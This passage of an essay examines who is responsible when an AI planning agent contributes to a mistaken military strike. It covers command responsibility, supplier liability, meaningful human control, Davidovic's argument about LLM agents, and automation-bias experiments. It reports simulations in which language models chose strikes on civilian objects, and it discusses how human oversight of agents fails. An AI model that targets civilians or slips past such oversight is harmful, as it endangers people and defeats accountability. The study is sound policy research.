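Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows from that decision. This is a good reply to the idea that the machine acted alone. At the river crossing, for example, somebody decided to have the headquarters use an agent to draw up target lists.

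A person can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for everything that follows from it. An officer who orders a convoy to drive at night is responsible for that order, but whether she is to blame for a crash depends on what she knew about the road and the drivers. The US position seems to allow for this distinction. According to the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, a document supporting the Pentagon's AI principles said that commanders would answer for their voluntary, intentional and informed actions in using AI. Whether an action was "informed" depends on what engineers and testers told the commander, so anyone judging the decision to deploy must also examine what they reported.

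### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a robot's actions beforehand, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Officers already do something similar when they take command.

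This partly answers Sparrow's worry about treating the officer unfairly, because she has agreed to the arrangement. It also guarantees that somebody must explain the strike and perhaps resign over it. But if she checked the agent carefully and it still failed, accusing her of carelessness would be wrong, whatever she signed. Her agreement also means less if refusing would have ended her career, or if nobody could tell her roughly how often the agent fails.

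### Command responsibility as a moral model

A court cannot easily treat an agent's mistake as a subordinate's crime. A moral version of command responsibility avoids this obstacle, because people can blame a superior for poor supervision even if no subordinate committed a crime. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025), Oimann and Salatino of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels examine this model in light of psychological experiments.

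Some of the evidence supports the model. In one experiment, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's bombing case to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. German and American participants held the commander more responsible when she sent an autonomous aircraft than when she sent a human pilot, while Japanese participants held her equally responsible in both cases. But participants still blamed her less than they blamed a human pilot who carried out the bombing, so not all of the pilot's responsibility passed to her. They were also quite willing to blame the machine.

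Other experiments are less encouraging. Emilie Caspar and colleagues found that in a hierarchy, both the person who gave an order and the person who carried it out had a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its results. Researchers often measure this by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter when people act themselves. Oimann and Salatino think the finding calls for caution in extending the model to machines but isn't enough to reject it, because societies already hold commanders responsible for human subordinates despite the same effect.

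That conclusion seems right. Estimating short intervals in a laboratory is very different from working in a wartime headquarters, and a commander can feel less responsible without being less responsible. The finding may matter more for how she behaves, because she may check an agent's plan less carefully if approving it feels less like her own act.

The model still depends on whether the commander could supervise. If her superiors told her that the agent searched every database, much of the blame moves to them.

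### The moral crumple zone

An inquiry determined to find someone responsible may blame whoever was nearest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a human operator who takes the blame for an accident she had limited power to prevent protects the technology's reputation.

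One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning returned. French investigators cited the system's feedback and the crew's training and actions, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

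The rules also pushed blame towards the crew. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much the autopilot flies it. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. So when the handover goes badly, under these rules only the pilot has failed. A defence ministry could easily repeat this with planning agents. If an agent passes its tests by delivering a list for human review, every error the reviewers miss will count as theirs.

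Elish found the same pattern after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

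The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press reported a computer error. Elish notes that these accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have seen the malfunction. A strike on a clinic is more likely to resemble the air crash, because it becomes public almost at once and everyone can see that a commander approved it.

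A few famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and Elish writes more about public perceptions than legal liability. Her concept also does not mean the operator is blameless. The Air France pilots made a basic flying error, and an inquiry should include that in its findings.

### Two bad inquiries into the river crossing

Suppose an inquiry finds that the agent behaved unpredictably, the two officers followed procedure, and the commander reasonably relied on them. It calls the strike a tragic accident and ends its investigation. The inquiry looked for one person with full control and full knowledge, found no one, and overlooked the people who each had partial control and partial knowledge.

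A second inquiry reprimands the two officers for missing the clinic. They did miss it, but they did not choose the databases or decide how long the check would last. A reprimand may satisfy the public while leaving the next headquarters with the same agent and the same one-hour check.

It is harder to judge whether the commander deserves blame. If she set the one-hour limit herself and could have allowed two, blaming her is fair. If a higher headquarters imposed it and ignored her objections, she is in the crumple zone with her officers. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, commanders must already answer for AI-derived target recommendations that they did not build. That is a reason to look at the builders too, though it does not excuse a commander who could have asked for a better check.

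A better inquiry would ask who could have prevented the mistake in the previous two years with reasonable effort or expense. It need not divide a fixed amount of blame among those responsible, because a ministry's negligence does not make a commander any less careless.

### Developers, testers and data owners

The engineers who connected the agent to only some databases could foresee that it would miss what was in the others, and their responsibility does not depend on having foreseen this particular clinic. Sparrow would let a warning to the buyer transfer responsibility, but that should depend on how specific the warning is. An officer who reads "this agent cannot search the medical register" knows what to check, while one who reads "outputs may contain errors" does not.

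*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses command responsibility and adapting accessory liability to such crimes. Accessory liability punishes people who help someone else commit an offence. It could reach an engineer who knowingly prepared an AI agent for unlawful strikes, but it would poorly suit one who forgot to connect a database.

Testing can show that the choice of model matters. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions for rival countries. All three sometimes targeted civilian objects, with LLaMA 3.1 averaging 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaging 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. These were unmodified commercial models, now outdated,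 and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how adapted military systems behave. But a ministry that saw similar results for the models it was considering and bought the worse one without good reason could hardly say that nobody controlled the risk.

If the testers never tried the agent on outdated records, they may share the blame for the clinic. If they did test it on such records and an official deployed it anyway, the official bears more of the blame.

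The note about the clinic had been in another database for up to two years. The clerk who entered it may have done her job perfectly. Whoever ran the target database without a procedure for importing corrections is more likely to be responsible.

### Suppliers and the government contractor defence

A contract between a ministry and a supplier can specify who pays if the software fails and cap the amount. But the patients at the clinic are not parties to it, and a clause that makes the customer responsible for all decisions does not settle whether the supplier was careless. The contract may also leave unclear whether the company must give its records to an inquiry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems in US states, where private contractors were unable or unwilling to explain their software's mistakes. Responsibility is even harder to trace when several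 companies build one system. Drinkall lists Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft as partners in Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for AI-assisted planning.

In the United States, suppliers can also use the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court set it out in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, because it opened outward against the pressure of the water. The court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design defect if it can show three things:

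- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Each condition is hard to apply to a planning agent. A ministry might ask for software that "proposes courses of action" without specifying which sources it should search, and a court might not consider that reasonably precise. An agent whose behaviour varies may conform to its specifications one day and not the next. A supplier may know that its agent sometimes misses relevant databases but not which ones it will miss at a particular headquarters. Boyle concerned equipment design, so it does not clearly settle what happens when the company's engineers work at the headquarters and change the settings themselves.

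Even if that defence failed, a supplier might still avoid liability by arguing that the claims arose from combat. In 1988, a US Navy cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after mistaking the airliner for a fighter. Relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis air defence system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat. If families from the clinic sued an American supplier, a court could reject their claims for the same reason.

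The court in Boyle reasoned partly that the design choices belonged to the government, which is immune from many such suits. The victims may therefore be unable to sue either the company or the state that approved its design. Lawmakers and judges created that gap, and it would exist even if everyone understood the agent perfectly. Neither the company's defense nor the state's immunity prevents the ministry from enforcing its contract, refusing further business or prosecuting fraud.

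### The people who set the pace, and ministers

People on the commander's own side decided how many staff would check targets and how long they would have, even though the enemy decided when to cross the river. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, shows how such decisions can be overlooked. Early reports blamed the operators, but Elish points out that managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about a recurring blockage, and that workers had been told to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

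A minister is further from the strike and will rarely have the knowledge that a criminal charge requires. But she may have approved buying the agent, cut staff because it would save work, and promised the public faster decisions. Even if she has never heard of the clinic, she can foresee that less checking will let more errors through.

Senior officials also have a motive to describe such choices as technical. Filler calls AI a potential "moral car wash", because confidence scores and layers of validation can make leaders feel that a procedure authorised the violence and that they did not. A parliamentary committee can challenge this without understanding language models. It can ask the minister to say who decided that an hour was enough for 40 targets, and what the testers had told her by then.

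## Meaningful human control

A parliamentary committee can ask a minister how long people had to check a target list, but it also needs some idea of how much checking is enough. Diplomats, armies and philosophers have tried to answer this with the concept of meaningful human control, which requires people to keep enough understanding of and influence over the use of force to be responsible for the result. Most of them were thinking of weapons that select their own targets. The concept applies less clearly to a planning agent that leaves final approval to a commander.

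### From a campaign paper to the UN

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked ministers to explain what that meant in practice. The group wanted meaningful human control over every individual attack.

The group added "meaningful" because some human control is easy to arrange. In later papers it argued that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control of the weapon. For that she needs predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and the place, enough time to judge and intervene, and a system that holds her to account. The commander at the river crossing lacks at least the information and the time.

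Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

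Many delegations liked the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because it was vague enough for states that disagreed about a ban. The UN expert group has since replaced it with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). Under the group's draft of December 2025, autonomous weapons need this judgment and control to comply with the law of war (quoted in Davidovic, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, 2026). Because the standard depends on context, the right amount may differ between a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and a drone over a town. States also increasingly accept that people may exercise their judgment before a weapon is deployed.

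Armed forces have adopted wordings of their own, some of which The Cove sets side by side.

| Source | Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Meaningful human control over individual attacks | How much control is meaningful |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Who judges, at what stage, and what level is appropriate |
| United Kingdom | Meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" | Whether involvement has to change anything |
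| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Whether the responsible person is also the one who judged |
| UN expert group | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Who decides what the context requires |

### Directive 3000.09

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgment. An article in the strategy and defence outlet War on the Rocks notes that the directive imposes rules on autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any type of them.

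In 2018 the United States told the UN expert group why it preferred the term "judgment" to "control". It argued that an operator may control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, if she approves by reflex whatever it recommends. A commander who fires a homing missile controls very little after launch but may have thought hard about the attack. This is a good argument, and it counts against the river-crossing approval, where the commander fully controls whether the strike happens but cannot judge what the building is.

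The current publicly available version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that it contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". According to Breaking Defense, he attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

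President Trump ordered a further revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to finish it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the directive every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending on 24 July. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 wording remains the safest guide to American policy.

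The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The river-crossing agent would probably meet this definition, because its users can watch it work, shut it down, and connect the missing database once they have learned about the clinic. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but it does so in a passage about free speech, surveillance and privacy that doesn't mention mistaken strikes.

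Members of Congress have tried to influence the revision. In a letter that covers targeting recommendations as well as weapons, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on a bill that would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define that phrase and would extend it from weapons to planning, where it is even harder to say what it requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House version of the annual defence bill leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon, and the Senate's rules may not be in the final law.

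The directive's concepts also fit planning errors poorly. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition of an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The river-crossing commander intended to hit the building but not a clinic, so an official could decide that the strike meets the definition or that it doesn't. The directive's safeguards mainly address weapons that malfunction or stray, but every weapon at the river crossing goes where its crew sends it.

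### The November 2026 review conference

In 2026 the UN expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. Its report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Before the meeting, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). They also blamed years of stalemate on the convention's practice of deciding by consensus, which lets a few states block the rest.

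The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November and gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Most states wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

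The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate, and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports both reactions.

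Agreement on a text matters even if its legal status is undecided, because armies can copy the wording into their own rules. But the negotiations are about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A planning agent whose list a commander approves is not such a weapon under the usual definition, so an instrument could enter into force without applying to the river crossing.

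### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to say what control consists of in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a philosophical account of moral responsibility, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. They extended this to machines through two conditions:

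- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** The outcome traces back to at least one person who can understand what the system does and its likely effects, and who can also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. A system with no operator may satisfy both, and one with an operator may fail both.

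The plan for the river crossing failed the test of tracking because it was the same as it would have been if the building had not been a clinic. The commander had a strong reason to spare medical buildings, and a note in a database recorded that this building was a clinic, but the agent never connected the two. It did respond to other reasons of hers, such as the 12-hour limit. Tracking therefore comes in degrees, and a ministry that claims it should be able to say which reasons its agent responds to. "System" here also has to include the people around the agent. If the two officers had compared the list with a medical register, the headquarters as a whole would have responded to the clinic even though the agent had not.

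Tracing requires at least one person who understood, or could easily have come to understand, both what the system could do and their own responsibility for its effects. In the river crossing case, the engineers knew which databases the agent could search, but they may have thought of themselves as office support and never pictured a target list. The commander knew she would answer for a strike but did not know what the agent could read. Unless there was such a person, the strike fails this test too.

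The phrase "could easily have acquired" can be read in more than one way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count people who are in a position to understand the system, so on a generous reading the commander satisfies the condition because she could have asked for a list of its databases, even though she never did. It seems fairer to count her only if someone at the headquarters could have answered in the time available. Otherwise, almost any commander would satisfy tracing with almost any system.

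A system can also meet one condition without the other. In the variant where an intelligence officer warns the commander that the agent has missed medical records, the commander understands both this weakness and her own position, so the strike now traces to her. An inquiry would find someone to blame, but the patients would be no safer, because the agent still does not respond to the presence of a clinic. The opposite case may be more common in a well-run force. An agent connected to every register might respond correctly to thousands of buildings while nobody at the headquarters understands how, and the lack of an answerable person would become apparent only when the agent failed.

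### In, on or out of the loop

Soldiers and journalists usually describe human control by the person's position relative to a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop watches the system and can stop it. When people are out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision.

The American military still uses the phrase "in the loop" to describe human control. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an expected change from people in the loop, who initiate actions, to AI that initiates actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, though relying on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas".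 A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

These terms work fairly well for the trigger of a weapon, since anyone can check whether a ship's defensive gun waits for an operator to approve each shot. But they can mislead even there. War on the Rocks objects that the word "loop" suggests continuous supervision, which people do not have over many conventional weapons either.

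These terms describe a plan much less well. At the river crossing, a person starts the process by making the request and a person ends it by approving the plan, so humans are in the loop by either measure. Suppose the agent looked at 2,000 buildings to produce its 40 targets. The commander can strike out any of the 40, but she has no say over the 1,960 buildings the agent passed over or the records it didn't read, because she never sees them. In the version where the agent also sends the tasking messages, people are out of the loop for those messages, but the clinic is hit for the same reason.

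A person could be put in the loop earlier, but not at every step. If the agent makes 500 queries and an officer spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take more than four hours, about all the time the headquarters should use for its own planning. The officer would also see only the queries the agent proposed. She would use her time better by approving the list of sources once and then looking for important ones that are missing.

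*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for the official definition and rules to treat software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would be an improvement because it would bring some planning agents under rules such as Directive 3000.09, and testers would have to examine the target selection as well as the missile. It would not settle how much human judgment the selection needs.

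### Davidovic's argument

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, thinks that for some agents no amount of human approval will be enough. Her April 2026 paper concerns agents built on large language models that do data fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors and sources into one picture, or that help to manage a battle. One can set out the argument in five steps:

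1. Such agents are useful because they show initiative, interpret material, set their own intermediate goals and remember.
2. The same features move judgment from people to the agent.
3. A requirement of human judgment means at least that someone's judgment is a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
4. Fusing and analysing the data largely determines why a force strikes one target and not another.
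5. So where these agents do that work in a lethal setting, the force cannot meet the requirement.

The first two steps rest on what each feature lets an agent do.

| Feature | Why a force would want it | What the agent then settles |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | It can send another sensor to look without asking an operator | When the evidence is good enough, and when to consult a person |
| Interpretation | It can make sense of a drone feed, a patrol report and an intercept that disagree | What an ambiguous report means, and what its own instructions mean |
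| Goal-setting | It can break an order to hold the air over a sector into tasks and reorder them | What the commander's intent requires from moment to moment |
| Memory | It can recall that a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush | Which past events shape its reading of new ones |

Davidovic distinguishes two kinds of authority that pass from people to AI agents. Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. She defines epistemic authority as the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices. An engineer can write a rule that the agent must consult a person below a certain level of confidence, but if a language model interprets the rule, the model still decides when the rule applies. For example, an agent might remember that shade from trees once changed the apparent colour of a vehicle, and so accept a lower level of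 confidence than it otherwise would.

She offers the third step as a minimum. People want human judgment for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions, and they disagree about how much they want. She thinks they can all agree that human judgment should be among the first things one would mention when explaining an outcome in ordinary language. Under that test, it is not enough that a strike required someone's signature.

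#### Three objections

Davidovic agrees that a human need not make a decision at every step. Someone might argue that the judgment people exercise when they build and test the agent is enough, since the UN talks already accept judgment before deployment. But if an agent keeps turning its orders into new intermediate goals based on what it remembers, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's may explain what it finally does. Human judgment stops serving its purpose when it is too far removed from the agent's actions. Davidovic does not say how far is too far, but calls this one of the most important questions in the debate.

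Another reply is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She takes this seriously, since real supervision would satisfy at least some of those who want human judgment. But the agent makes so many decisions, so quickly, that only another AI system could follow them. People would then supervise that second system, judging whether it was performing as expected rather than whether the building was a clinic. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

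The objection closest to the river crossing is that data fusion happens early, and a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder and that the suspect owns the same type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The officer's omission would explain the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

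The comparison works well for the clinic, but it also shows a limit of the argument. The police officer is a person, so human judgment still explains the wrongful charge, and everyone knows whom to question. With an agent, the explanation starts with a choice that no person made and then leads back to the people who connected the databases and set the time for the check. An explanation can have several key parts, but Davidovic sometimes writes as if the agent's selection were the only one.

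Her fifth step therefore seems too strong for cases where people can check the agent against information it did not select. If the officers had compared the 40 targets with a separate medical register, their judgment would have been part of the reason each building stayed on the list. The step is more plausible where no such check is possible, for example when an agent has weighed thousands of conflicting sensor readings in a few minutes. Experiments on human reliance on machines can measure how often people use the checks they have, but her argument does not depend on any such experiments.

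Davidovic's conclusion also goes beyond the UN wording. The draft demands human judgment and control over autonomous weapons, and an agent that advises a commander is not an autonomous weapon. If Davidovic is right, such an agent still defeats the purpose of that demand. That may be the more important point, but a government could reject it without breaking its word. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have got with these agents. Her main example is Lattice, Anduril's battle-management system, and she says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it.

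#### Two ways forward

Davidovic rejects a ban on language-model agents for these tasks as unrealistic, because armies and industry already use such agents for similar work. She leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world.

She also proposes changing what people expect from human judgment. Governments should stop relying mainly on it to reduce risk in parts of the process where it cannot have any effect. There, she writes, a final human signature is little more than "window-dressing" and distracts from measures that might work. She wants new methods of testing, including tests of people and machines together, and guardrails that no language model interprets. Where people can still exercise judgment, governments should limit how far that judgment may be from the outcome. The limit should depend on why they wanted human judgment and on how people assign causes in law and ordinary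 speech.

Most of this is sensible. A fixed rule that rejects any target within a set distance of a registered medical site would have rejected the clinic as a target, provided the register was up to date, without needing anyone's judgment on the day. But removing human judgment from part of the process also leaves one fewer place to look for someone who answers for the decision. Davidovic says that people who oversee other AI systems will need different arrangements for responsibility, but does not say what those should be.

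### Meaningful human command

Other researchers have responded to the same difficulty by proposing that humans command autonomous systems rather than control them. Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposed this in a 2023 chapter that compares autonomous weapons with medical treatment. A patient can sign an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do if she later cannot speak for herself. Devitt suggests an "advance control directive", in which people decide beforehand, with time to deliberate, what a system may do in situations too fast or too slow for human attention.

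Hepworth and colleagues, also mainly Australian, argue that meaningful human control assumes that machines are simple and that an operator micromanages them. In Australian doctrine, control is authority over part of what subordinates do, while command combines responsibility, authority and accountability with the work of deciding and leading. On this view, human influence comes from the rules and training of the whole team of people and machines, and nobody has to guide each action. The proposal has the same problems as treating an agent like a trusted subordinate, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

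They also differ from Davidovic on the selection of information. They write that an AI system that combines sensor data into a shared picture does influence the commander, but so does every piece of information that a person assesses. That is true, and a fair warning against treating all influence as a loss of control, but it doesn't address her worry about who chose the information and whether anyone can ask them why.

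Suppose the river-crossing commander had signed an advance control directive a month earlier, barring any building from the target list until a named officer had compared it with the medical register. The officer would answer for skipping the comparison, and the commander would answer for allowing too little time for it. If the register was wrong, an inquiry could go to the people who keep it. The commander would also have been better placed to exercise judgment when she signed the directive than when she gave the approval, because she had days to think and could have called in an engineer.

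Suppose the directive says only that the staff will verify targets as far as feasible. The officers spend their hour verifying, everyone follows the directive, and the force hits the clinic. The commander is still accountable because she holds the post, but the strike can be traced to her only if she knew, or could have found out, that the agent did not search the medical database. Meaningful human command therefore satisfies the tracing condition only if the rules are specific and the person who signs them understands the system they govern.

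The medical comparison is also weak because a patient who signs a care directive accepts a risk to herself, while a commander accepts one on behalf of other people and so has less right to guess. The commander's directive will also go out of date faster, since engineers may give the agent new tools and data after she signs it. Someone would need to be responsible for reopening the directive after each such change, with the power to suspend the agent until the commander has read what changed.

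## Whether human approval is a real check

A commander can order a named officer to compare every building with the medical register, but the order protects the clinic only if that officer can find a mistake and is willing to report it. Approval works as a check if it stops bad plans and lets good ones through. For that, the person approving needs four things:

- Enough time to examine each item, which takes longer than reading it.
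- Independent information, meaning a source that the agent neither wrote nor selected.
- Competence, both in the subject and in the ways this particular agent tends to fail.
- Freedom to refuse, without suffering for it later.

Witnesses made much the same point to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. The person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system, she said, according to Military Times. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that a small change in a statistical system's input can produce a very different output. This makes competence harder to acquire, because learning from past errors may not help an officer recognise new ones.

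An officer's freedom to refuse is easy to neglect because every officer has it on paper. In practice, it depends largely on what happens to an entry that nobody has checked. If the entry stays on the target list until someone objects, an officer who runs out of time has approved it by saying nothing. If it stays off the list until someone clears it, the force loses some targets when time runs out but does not destroy a clinic mistaken for a target.

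### Two failures of older automation

People who supervise machines make two opposite mistakes, and both have led air defence crews to kill people. They accept the machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias), or they reject good output and rely on their own worse judgement (algorithm aversion).

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. If this one-sentence account of a complicated event is right, the people in the loop made the result worse.

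In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two friendly-fire accidents that killed three people. The system was supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation routinely defaulted to the automated settings, which made the problem worse and meant that the crews were doing roughly what they had been taught to do.

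Teaching crews to distrust the machine in response to the Patriot losses would make another Vincennes more likely. In both cases, the crew needed a quick way to check whether the machine was right.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 when he was a Pentagon official, has studied this problem with Lauren Kahn. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They asked participants to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail.

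After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and part of the picture was often hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

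People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the questions about AI correctly, so the top of the scale probably included few experts. Still, the result is a reason to worry about preparing officers with a short introductory course.

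#### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, where one of the three researchers works. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows how often each group changed its answer after receiving advice.

| Advice | Public | Cadets |
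|---|---|---|
| From an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| From a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| From an adviser described as extensively tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| From an adviser described as still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The overall rates in the paper's summary statistics are higher (23 per cent for the public and 14 per cent for the cadets), but the gap between the groups is similar. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. They suggest military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it.

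The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is close to the result expected from guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can recognise the aircraft. The difference between the groups may therefore be due as much to the cadets' skill at reading wing shapes as to a wiser attitude towards AI.

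Kahn and colleagues are impressed that cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as better tested. That is sensible in general, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description said. The cadets were responding to a label, which a supplier could also provide. The officers at the river crossing would probably have trusted an agent that had passed its tests, but it still would not have searched the other database.

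Participants also worked under easier conditions than those in a headquarters, because they could look at the aircraft themselves and no superior was waiting for an answer. The officers at the river crossing have no picture of the clinic to check the word "depot" against.

#### Evidence of too little trust

In other experiments, people did not simply defer to machines. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its predictions and their own information as statistically independent.

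The second mistake is easy to make with a target list. If an officer's map and the agent's list both draw on the same old record, their agreement is almost no evidence about the building. The benefit of contextual information is more encouraging, because it suggests that a human reviewer is most useful when she has information the machine lacks.

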